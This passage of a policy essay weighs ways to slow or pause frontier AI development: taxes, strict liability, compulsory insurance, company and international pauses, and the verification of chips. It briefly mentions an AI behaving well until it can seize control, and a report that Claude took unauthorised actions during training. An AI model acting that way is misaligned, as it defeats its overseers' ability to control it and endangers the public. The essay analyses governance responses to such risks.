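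Neither measure is designed to slow research. An electricity tax applies to serving customers as much as to training, and a one-time levy on stock doesn't change the cost of the next training run. Faivre and Cen also hope that AI taxes will pay for oversight. The money would help understaffed regulators, but one funded by a tax on research compute would lose part of its budget whenever development slowed.

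### Negligence and strict liability

Under liability law, what a company pays depends on what injured people can prove. Weil (2024) explains in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that under existing American doctrine they generally have to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. They must name a reasonable step, other than not building or not releasing the system, that would have prevented the injury. Negligence law can therefore push a company to test and monitor its models, but it gives the company no reason to pause if it has taken the usual precautions. Courts also tend to judge care by what the rest of the industry does, so the standard is low if the whole industry is careless.

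Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and Weil argues that they could treat the training and release of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI in the same way. State legislatures could also require courts to do so. An AI company would then have to account for the cost of every accident it causes, including those it could have prevented only by waiting to train or release the system.

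Many legal scholars favour strict liability because AI systems are so opaque that negligence will usually be impossible to prove. Geistfeld (2026) objects in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that these scholars overlook how strict liability affects insurance. If it greatly raises the cost of insuring against injuries, it could harm the people it is supposed to protect.

European law has moved some way towards strict liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability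 Directive that would have made negligence claims easier, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

In the United States, liability is mainly a matter of state law. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court. These European and American measures help people claim compensation for injuries that have already happened, but don't charge a company for creating a risk of catastrophe.

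### Harms larger than the company

Suppose a training run carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. A strictly liable company would take that whole amount into account only if it could pay the whole trillion:

| Company and harm | Most it could pay | Expected cost at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion harm, unlimited assets | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
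| $1 trillion harm, $500 billion in assets | $500 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion harm, $20 billion in assets | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |
| A harm nobody survives | Nothing | Nothing |

The difference affects which precautions are worth buying. Safety work that costs $3 billion and halves the risk would save a company facing the full $10 billion an expected $5 billion, so the company would pay for it. The same work would save the company with $500 billion only an expected $2.5 billion, which is less than the work costs, so that company would not. Weil writes in the magazine Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to avoid doing more harm.

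The limit also favours companies with fewer assets. If B has $500 billion in assets, its expected damages of $5 billion exceed its expected profit of $1 billion, and it gives up the run. If B is a start-up with $20 billion in assets, it expects to pay only $0.2 billion and goes ahead with the same run.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds it extremely unlikely that a $20 billion bill would exhaust Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each have net assets in the hundreds of billions. Liability can therefore influence how these companies guard against harms of that size, but it has much less influence over how they guard against a catastrophe fifty times larger. A court could collect more by also holding suppliers and business partners liable, but Weil estimates, in the discussion below the 2024 article, that this would raise the largest harm anyone could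 pay for by less than a factor of ten.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's main remedy is to make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens, through punitive damages, which a court adds to victims' compensation. If an AI caused a smaller harm of a kind that could have become a catastrophe, its developer would pay for the risk it had taken as well as for the harm.

The company with $500 billion expects to pay $5 billion too little for its risk of a trillion-dollar harm. If it also has a 10% chance of a near miss, punitive damages of $50 billion for that near miss would make up the shortfall, since 10% of $50 billion is $5 billion. If the chance is only 1%, the damages would have to be $500 billion, which is everything the company owns, and if the chance is lower still, the company could not pay enough to make up the shortfall.

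Weil acknowledges the proposal's main weakness, which is that an AI that behaves well until it can seize control causes no earlier harm for which a court could award damages. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Weil would therefore make damages larger the more the precautions that would have prevented the small harm also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A judge would need an estimate of that reduction, and safety researchers don't yet have a reliable one.

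American law would also have to change. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on a harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. A legislature can also announce the rule before the first accident, while courts have to wait for a case. If AI improves very rapidly, the first case might still be on appeal when a dangerous system is built.

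Even full damages would not cover all the harm one company can cause. When a company advances the frontier, its rivals may rush and take less care. In an article for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that holding the first company liable for what its rivals then do would be neither feasible nor appropriate. A cap that bound all of them would directly address this pressure to rush.

Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. Weil's argument is good for harms that a company can pay for and that happen in small versions first,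 but the critics have the stronger case on sudden catastrophes.

### Heavier liability for the most capable systems

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes applying the strictest rules only to systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable all at once. He would treat building or running such a system as abnormally dangerous. Everyone responsible for it would be strictly liable, and a victim could recover full damages from any of them. In some cases executives would also face personal criminal liability.

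A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system lacked one of the three properties, or by making a convincing safety case. A narrow system that predicts protein shapes would qualify however good it was, and so would a general assistant of modest ability. This would encourage developers to build specialised tools instead of general agents, which a flat tax doesn't do.

Personal liability partly overcomes the limit set by a company's assets. An executive whose company is already certain to go bankrupt still has a reason to avoid prison, unless the harm would leave no courts. Aguirre hopes that companies would decline to build artificial general intelligence until they could make it trustworthy. If they didn't, judges could order a halt to training that clearly endangered the public. Such an order would prohibit the training rather than make it more expensive, and the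 judge would need the same foresight as an authority that licenses training. Aguirre, too, would combine liability with limits on compute and, eventually, licences.

All forms of liability deter a company only as much as it believes it could cause harm, so the companies that most underestimate the danger are deterred least. If executives put the chance of a trillion-dollar harm at 0.01% instead of 1%, their expected liability is $100 million instead of $10 billion, and they will hardly change their plans.

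### Compulsory insurance

Weil would require developers to buy insurance before training or releasing an advanced model, with more cover required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company could go ahead only if an insurer sold it a policy it could afford, so an insurer with a different view of the risk could stop a project that an overconfident chief executive would approve.

The premium is unlikely to stop anyone. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reports from conversations with insurers that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at around 6% to 10% of the sum insured per year. At 10%, even a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, or 4% of the cost of a $5 billion training run, so Company B could pay it and still expect a profit.

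If insurance were compulsory and insurers refused to sell it, every AI developer could have to stop. Trout expects the market to fail if the required cover is much above $500 million. The largest commercial insurance arrangements for any industry appear to reach at most $20 billion, and the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion, nearly all of which would be needed to cover a trillion-dollar harm. A requirement of $100 million would add a minor expense, but one of $2 billion might halt frontier development even though legislators had not voted for a halt.

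The largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, could avoid the halt if the law let them insure themselves through captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. Smaller developers without the money to do this would have to stop. The effect on AI safety would depend on whether the largest companies were also the most careful.

Trout doesn't want a halt, and calls one caused by a lack of insurance "a pyrrhic victory". Trout recommends requiring a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, and banning captives, which are insurers owned by the company they cover. The developers would then form a mutual, an insurer they own jointly, as American nuclear operators did. If they failed to, the government could force insurers to share the risk. A mutual would have a strong reason to inspect its members, because each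 would pay for the others' accidents. It would also remove the insurance shortage that might have caused a pause.

The policy limit caps an insurer's losses, much as a company's assets cap what it can pay in damages. An insurer that has sold a $2 billion policy loses $2 billion whether the harm is $2 billion or $1 trillion. At a 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the insurer's expected loss is only $20 million. The policy is therefore useful mainly because the insurer can inspect the company and require precautions. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes will also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have common causes.

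Insurers already exclude most of the losses that such a law would be meant to cover. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies have mostly covered ordinary AI mistakes because they didn't mention AI, but insurers are starting to add exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. They define generative AI as any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) reports that the insurer Berkley has an AI exclusion that it calls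 "absolute".

Insurers haven't settled on excluding AI altogether. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) suggested that some might charge extra for AI risks instead of refusing to cover them. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a divided market in which most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

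These exclusions don't delay frontier training now, because developers can train without insurance. If insurance were compulsory and the law accepted policies with the usual exclusions, companies could comply while remaining uninsured against the catastrophes that worried legislators. If the law required policies to cover those catastrophes, companies might find no insurer willing to sell them one, and so be unable to train legally.

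### When a higher price produces a pause

A charge produces a pause only if it exceeds the gain expected by the most optimistic developer it covers, and continues to do so as AI becomes more valuable. A legislature with the votes for a 700% tax could probably pass a cap instead, which doesn't require estimating what Company A expects to earn. A tax makes more sense if the Senate can pass a bill only through budget reconciliation, or if the tax supplements a cap by slowing companies before they reach it.

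A pause that happened because developers could not get insurance would be less secure. It would end when one acceptable insurer decided to sell coverage, perhaps to enter a new market, even if no one had learned to control the next model. To make the pause last, legislators would have to specify what a developer must show before an insurer may cover it, which would turn the insurance requirement into a licensing law.

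A slowdown is a more realistic aim for a tax on research compute, if the tax rate rises over time. Liability can also slow a company when waiting is the cheapest precaution. Suppose that postponing a training run by six months costs a company $1 billion in profit, and that better tests developed in that time would cut the risk of a trillion-dollar harm from 1% to 0.7%. Since a company can't pay more in damages than it has in assets, one with $500 billion would save $1.5 billion in expected damages by waiting, which is more than the profit it would lose. A start-up with $20 billion would save only $60 million, so it would go ahead with the run.

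If safety work costs less than waiting, a liable company will pay for it and keep to its schedule. If Company A had to bear the full $10 billion of expected harm, its expected profit would fall from $15 billion to $5 billion. Spending $3 billion to halve the risk would raise its expected profit to $7 billion, and it would still train the model.

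## Pauses by one company, one country or several countries

A twelve-month halt has different effects depending on who must observe it. If only the leading American company stops, a rival three months behind passes it in about three months and the frontier keeps moving. If every American company stops, the frontier stays roughly where it is until foreign developers catch up, which may take about a year. If the United States and China both stop, the frontier stays there for as long as both comply and nobody else catches up.

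| Who stops | Who has to agree | How long the frontier can stand still | Hardest thing to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its management | Months at most | Whether the rest of its research has slowed |
| Every company in the leading country | One government | Perhaps a year | How close foreign developers are |
| The leading countries | At least two governments | Years, if the agreement holds | Whether anyone has hidden chips or secret research |

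### One company

A company can stop without waiting for a law, but it has strong reasons not to promise this in advance. Anthropic used to have a policy of pausing if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, but it weakened that language in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the version that took effect on 24 February contains no unconditional commitment and leaves the decision to Anthropic's leadership. The stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". That is plausible if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, but it also makes the commitment weakest under intense competition, when a pause would be most useful.

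In June Anthropic called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A company with public shareholders will find it harder to pause on its own.

OpenAI paused some work on models in August because its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough to carry on. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments after Claude took unauthorised actions. The pause was to last while the company installed real-time monitoring, and it also moved about 150 product engineers to security,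 reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each company decided for itself what to pause and when, so neither pause restrained the other company.

In September Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed to doing this regardless of what its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

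The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) would slow AI development rather than pause it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

### The six-week delay

The same essay, of 30 November, announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the delay the same day. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay.

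Lifland's median estimate of the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities is only two to three days, because Anthropic's researchers kept working. They could spend the six weeks testing methods, generating data and preparing the later stages of training, and could use chips the run would otherwise have occupied. A run that starts in January can use what they learned since November, so the model arrives later but is better. As a rough check, suppose the final run makes up a tenth of the research effort. Holding back that tenth for 42 days loses about four days of progress, and extra experiments on the free chips recover some of that.

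Amodei is right that six weeks is very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops alone can lose much of its lead over competitors in six weeks, even though the world gains almost no time. *Pacing the Frontier* describes this pressure against stopping alone.

The delay may still do good in other ways. Better security makes theft less likely, regardless of when the next model arrives. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. If they stay there, the move could slow the company more than the delay does.

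Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens this offer to a driver in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, more than twice the 37 days that Gould and Bostock estimate. They conclude that neither this wait nor the 60-day version would gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

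### Coordinated pausing and competition law

If several companies stopped together, none would lose ground to the others. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way to organise this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work. They all study the capability and add safeguards, and they resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

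The scheme could rely on public pressure alone, a contract among the developers, a single auditor they all hire, or a law. It is attractive because a company that discovers a danger doesn't fall behind by reporting it. Its weak point is that the danger has to be discovered first. Under a voluntary version, a company that expects to fail a test can postpone it, and a company with a commercial lead may prefer to fix the problem quietly. An auditor with access to unreleased models would reduce both temptations.

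Competition law is the main legal obstacle to a pause agreed between companies. When competitors agree not to make a better product, they do what a cartel does when it restricts supply. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and Article 101 of the EU's main treaty has a similar rule. A safety motive is a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe construction.

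The antitrust obstacle doesn't apply to a company that stops by its own decision, or to companies that obey a law. Companies also have some room to coordinate voluntarily. Sharing information about dangers is probably legally safer than agreeing on when to train. The Justice Department can say in a letter beforehand whether it intends to challenge an agreement, though the letter doesn't stop private lawsuits. Congress could also pass an exemption, but it would have to be narrow so that the leading companies couldn't use safety as a reason to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Amodei accepts that some of the most useful forms of coordination will need government support. Axios quotes Anthropic as wanting a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the whole industry as soon as possible.

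### The United States alone

A law that stops every American company would keep them from gaining on one another, but Chinese companies could still catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress depends on America's, and a halt would leave Chinese companies with no new American work to copy. They now train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and use methods that American researchers discovered. They may also steal models and algorithms.

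Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses this in an equation:

follower's speed = own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability, and δ is the share of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Suppose the gap is 60 points and the follower gains 10 points a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from the leader. At that speed it would catch up in six months. But after the leader halts, the 8 points shrink along with the gap. With 30 points left, the follower learns only 4 points a month from the leader, and with 10 left, little more than 1. The first 30 points take almost four months, and so do the last 10. In general,

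catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

where u is the ratio of learning to own research at the moment of the halt. Here u is 4 and δ is 8/60, which gives 12.1 months, or twice the apparent lead.

Gan's argument explains how a six-month lead could take a year to close, but it isn't independent evidence that it would, because Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project. Gan then works out how much of the follower's initial progress must come from learning from the leader, and gets 81%. In a simplified version of the calculation, a four-month lag would require 94% and an eight-month lag 58%. Nobody has measured the true share. If Chinese developers could keep pace through their own research alone, they would catch up in six months.

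Another reason for doubt is that an American halt could lead the Chinese government to spend more on chips, or persuade researchers and investors to leave the United States. Stealing the newest American model would also close most of the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project concedes that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, and concludes that pacing while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead at the highest levels of capability.

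A slowdown reduces the lead more gradually than a halt. In the example, a leader that keeps gaining at least 2 points a month is never overtaken, because the follower gains only 2 points a month on its own. But if the leader gains 4 points a month, the gap shrinks towards 15 points, and the time it could then halt completely without being overtaken falls from 12 months to about five. A government that wants to save its lead for the most dangerous period therefore has to account for how much of it a slowdown would use up.

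A rule that would otherwise improve safety can reduce it if a competitor isn't covered. In Gan's scenario, unrestrained development in the leading country has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is no follower, a ceiling on monthly risk lowers this to 65%, and an age limit on the models that do AI research lowers it to 68%. If a follower is racing, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere is 80% without any rule, 97% with the risk ceiling and 87% with the age limit. Both rules slow the leader mostly at the end, which gives a less careful follower time to catch up with very dangerous models of its own.

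A twelve-month halt at the start does much better. If the leader alone halts and keeps up its safety research, the global risk falls to 29%. If both countries halt for those twelve months, it falls to 27%. Including the follower therefore helps mainly by allowing a longer halt, and a mutual halt of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that whichever country completes its AI first ends the danger from both. If the other country continues to the end, the risk is still 79% after a 24-month mutual halt, so the results show how the rules interact but shouldn't be used to estimate the actual risk.

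Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether one country alone has enough time. Lifland interprets Amodei as thinking that the right choices can make the risk very small without much international coordination. Lifland wants many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland also thinks an immediate pause would show China that the United States is serious about negotiating. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Even so, the AI Futures Project thinks a domestic rule is worth having first, because China may choose to follow and the government and auditors would gain experience.

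### What states would have to verify

Governments that distrust each other would have to check the chips, what they are used for, and the research that makes each chip more useful.

| To check | What inspectors can do now | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them in declared data centres, follow sales, look for large sites and heavy power use | Small sites, and chips sold before anyone kept a register |
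| Workloads | Read logs, measure power and network traffic, repeat a sample of jobs | No equipment that resists tampering by a state and also protects secrets |
| Research | Interview researchers, place auditors in laboratories, require publication | A small team, or a group of AI agents, can work unseen |

Intelligence services might miss a hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips. At the speed assumed for the MIRI draft agreement, those chips would take just over three years to perform 10^26 operations and just under four months to perform 10^25. The site is therefore no threat if training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations, but it becomes one if better methods reduce the requirement to 10^25. The AI Futures Project calls unmonitored chips "dark compute" and wants governments to prevent them from accumulating before any agreement exists, because chips that were never recorded cannot be counted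 later.

Rival states would need special hardware as well as auditors to check each other's workloads. One candidate is a network tap, which records the traffic on a data centre's cables. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of the declared jobs on a trusted machine and compare the results with the recording. If they repeat 1% of the jobs, a state that mislabels 300 jobs has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of escaping detection. Chips often give slightly different results when they repeat a job, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat might exploit. The recordings would also contain customers' data and trade secrets.

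Software could help verify a pause. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that signs a statement of which program it has run. A company would struggle to forge that statement without physically tampering with its own chips, which the AI Futures Project considers unlikely. Tampering is a greater risk with a state, which has more engineers, more reason to try, and control of the building that houses the chips.

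Because of these gaps, an agreement that came into force tomorrow would be crude. The group thinks each country might have to shut down the large majority of its AI chips for a time. With preparation, engineers could alter data centres so that they still answer customers' questions but can't train models. Both approaches would limit frontier development about equally, but the first would take AI away from most of its users. That difference is the best argument for funding verification technology before anyone decides to pause.

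Research is the hardest activity to check. The group's plan for an international deal, Plan A, would make all AI research public, so that no company could profit from a private discovery and any missing result would look suspicious. But publication would also give the methods to anyone outside the agreement, including secret projects that share none of their own research.

The United States and China are still far from such arrangements. In a footnote, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline lets one government warn the other, but gives neither access to the other's data centres.

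### Breakout time

Inspection only helps if a government can still respond when it discovers a violation. The permitted level of capability should therefore depend on the breakout time, which is how long it would take to get from that level to a dangerous one. In the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, negotiators chose limits on enrichment, uranium stocks and centrifuges that would together keep Iran at least a year away from having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

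In AI development, as in uranium enrichment, the last steps are the quickest. By the time uranium is 20% enriched, about nine-tenths of the work of making it suitable for a bomb is done. In Gan's model, AI research becomes ten times as fast between the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering and the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Research speed also rises with the square root of compute. The table applies those two assumptions to a violator who starts at the permitted level, knows the leader's methods and has a fixed amount of compute. The leader's compute is what it would have had 15 months into the takeoff, when it would have been halfway. Times are in months.

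| Permitted level | Violator has all the leader's research compute | A tenth of it | A hundredth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the range | 13 | 42 | 132 |
| A quarter of the way | 7 | 22 | 68 |
| Halfway | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Suppose inspectors need a year to find and stop a secret project. If they are sure nobody could hide more than a hundredth of the leader's compute, they can safely permit AI halfway along the range. If somebody might hide a tenth, permitting the same AI would leave them only ten months, so the limit has to be lower. Knowing more about where the chips are therefore lets people use more capable AI during the pause.

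These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, so a sensible target for breakout time would be well above the time inspectors need. If the estimate was three times too long, an agreement designed for a breakout time of three years would still leave one year, while an agreement designed for one year would leave four months.

The limit also has to fall if somebody publishes a method that makes training much more efficient. Lowering it could mean withdrawing or even destroying models that companies already sell, which the companies would resist. Negotiators can't set an effective limit below the best model whose parameters anyone can download, because every violator could start from that model. If that model already leaves too little time, negotiators have to restrict chips more tightly instead.

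### Why growing compute shortens the time to respond

Breakout time shrinks during a pause even if everybody complies. In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, and both countries stop capability research but keep building data centres. The visible gap in capability stays the same, but compute doubles every six months, so the speed of any research that somebody starts doubles every year. A secret project needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier if it begins on the first day of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins after one year, and 5.7 months if it begins after two.

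Gan then asks how much monitoring it takes to make cheating unattractive, and whether both governments would pay for it. Each government values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and an undetected secret advance at 3.2. If it is caught in time, the other side starts developing again and it gets only the 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance p of timely discovery satisfies

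1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) = 2.5

which gives p = 0.32. A chance of about one in three is enough to deter a government that weighs the outcomes in this way.

As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to find a violation sooner, so keeping the same chance of finding it in time costs more. A government will pay at most what it gains from restraint compared with a race, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the price of monitoring so that spending 1.5 lets inspectors find a secret project in 18 months on average, which gives them a 32% chance of finding it within 6.9 months. Once the time to respond is shorter than that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the agreement. This limit is reached at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.9 months.

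The figure of 18.9 months depends on numbers that Gan chose for illustration, including the values of 2.5, 1.0 and 3.2, and it moves a great deal when they change:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The other side needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The other side needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
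| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The time to respond to a secret advance by the leader also shrinks | 12.4 |
| Follower is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader | Never |

The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the same model, a leader that waited the full 36 months while the follower cheated from the start would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it before then, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

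Deterrence is also a weak guarantee against cheating. At the minimum level of monitoring, a government that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, which would take roughly three and a half times as much monitoring as they are willing to buy. An agreement that relies only on governments calculating that cheating isn't worth the risk is therefore dangerous if one of them miscalculates or has a leader who likes to gamble.

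In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute keeps growing, so a pause that also held the stock of chips constant would keep that time at 12 months if nobody secretly improved the methods. Plan A's pause is meant to last from 2035 to 2040. If compute kept doubling every six months, each country would end the pause with about a thousand times as much as it had at the start. A five-year pause therefore needs a limit on chip production, or much cheaper monitoring, in addition to a limit on AI models.

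### The case against relying on agreement

Even a well-designed agreement may never come about. In both Gan's model and Carlsmith's example, a race remains a stable outcome alongside cooperation. Inspection can remove the temptation to cheat on an agreement, but the parties may still not trust each other enough to sign one.

Many governments see openness as a danger. Gan cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves compliance also exposes a country's weaknesses. For example, an inspector who learns where every data centre is also has a list of targets. Gan's cost of monitoring covers only the resources used and not this security risk, so the true cost could be considerably higher.

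The threat behind the agreement may also not be believable. A government that discovers cheating is supposed to resume development, but if it believes a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the figure in Gan's scenario, it may prefer to keep waiting and let the other side win, and the cheat knows this. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater danger gives both countries more to gain from restraint but makes the threat to race harder to believe, so the agreement would need a different punishment, such as sanctions or an attack on the hidden data centre.

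An international agreement also takes longer to negotiate than a domestic law. The two governments would have to agree on auditors and then persuade other countries with large data centres to join. A government that refuses to act until then remains in a race while it waits.

An international agreement may still be worth seeking. The AI Futures Project expects a domestic halt to gain a year or so and an international one to gain years, potentially decades. If preparation takes as long as Lifland believes, a domestic halt can't provide enough time, however well the government runs it. One signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* comments that pacing works only if countries do it together, but that a bad version could make things worse. It therefore makes sense for a country to start with measures it can take alone that also make an agreement easier, such as registering chips and testing network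 taps on its own data centres.

### Trade pressure

A government can also try to slow a rival that has agreed to nothing. Gan compares three ways to do this, starting from a catch-up time of 12 months:

| Measure | Catch-up time in months |
|---|---|
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 |
| Cut the speed of its own research by a quarter | 13.5 |
| Halve the rate at which it learns from the leader | 14.9 |

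Export controls on chips correspond roughly to the first two, and better security against copying and theft to the third. Security gains the most time here because the follower gets most of its progress from the leader. Gan doesn't estimate the cost of any of these measures, and halving the spread of ideas may be much harder than halving the growth of a rival's chip supply.

Amodei wants to keep export controls while seeking coordination with China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The Chip Security bill would require a way to check where advanced chips are after export. This would help stop smuggling now and later give inspectors a partial register of those chips.

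Controls of this kind extend a lead but don't give the other country a reason to pause. Trade restrictions can, if they depend on what that country does. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Countries outside it lost suppliers and customers, and eventually nearly every country joined. The MIRI draft would similarly keep AI chips from non-members, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would bar chip exports to countries without comparable laws.

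The same idea could extend to ordinary goods. Suppose a country expects to gain $100 billion a year by continuing to develop AI, and sells goods worth $500 billion a year to the countries that have paused. Those countries would have to impose losses of more than a fifth of the value of that trade to change its decision. Tariffs might be enough to deter a country with a small AI industry that would like to host data centres for others, but not a government that expects superintelligence to determine who dominates the world, since no tariff could outweigh that gain.

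Threatening to withhold chips also becomes less effective each year, because China builds up its own supply chain faster when it can't buy abroad. A pause is harder to maintain if the Chinese government concludes that it is meant to keep China in second place. In Gan's game, the agreement lasts 18.9 months if each country expects half the control in a contested race. If the leader expects more than half, the follower has less to lose by cheating, so the agreement lasts only 10.8 months at 55% and 2.9 months at 60%.

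Countries that want to use trade restrictions to obtain an agreement should say in advance which inspections would end the restrictions. Access to AI services in monitored data centres is a safer reward to offer than advanced chips, because the seller can withdraw it at once, and a customer who copies the models gets no further than the level the agreement already permits. Every advanced chip sold shortens the time to respond if the agreement fails.

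## When to start, adjust and end a pause

Caps with the same limit, inspectors and members can have very different results depending on when they take effect and how they end. Inspectors mainly need to watch large training runs if a cap starts before anyone has trained a model that can automate AI research. If it starts a year later, when such a model exists, they may also have to search small groups of chips for copies of it.

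### Start now, wait for a trigger, or prepare first

People who think the danger is already here want to stop first and settle the details afterwards. *What happens after we stop AI* compares the situation to a house fire. You put out the fire, check that it is out, find the cause, and only then decide whether to use the stove again. The analogy suits a treaty less well than an order that one government can give alone, because states will want to know before they sign how they could resume development. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that some people see the lack of agreed exit conditions as a barrier to any deal.

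An early start may be popular. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. That figure combines two policies, so it doesn't measure support for pausing development alone.

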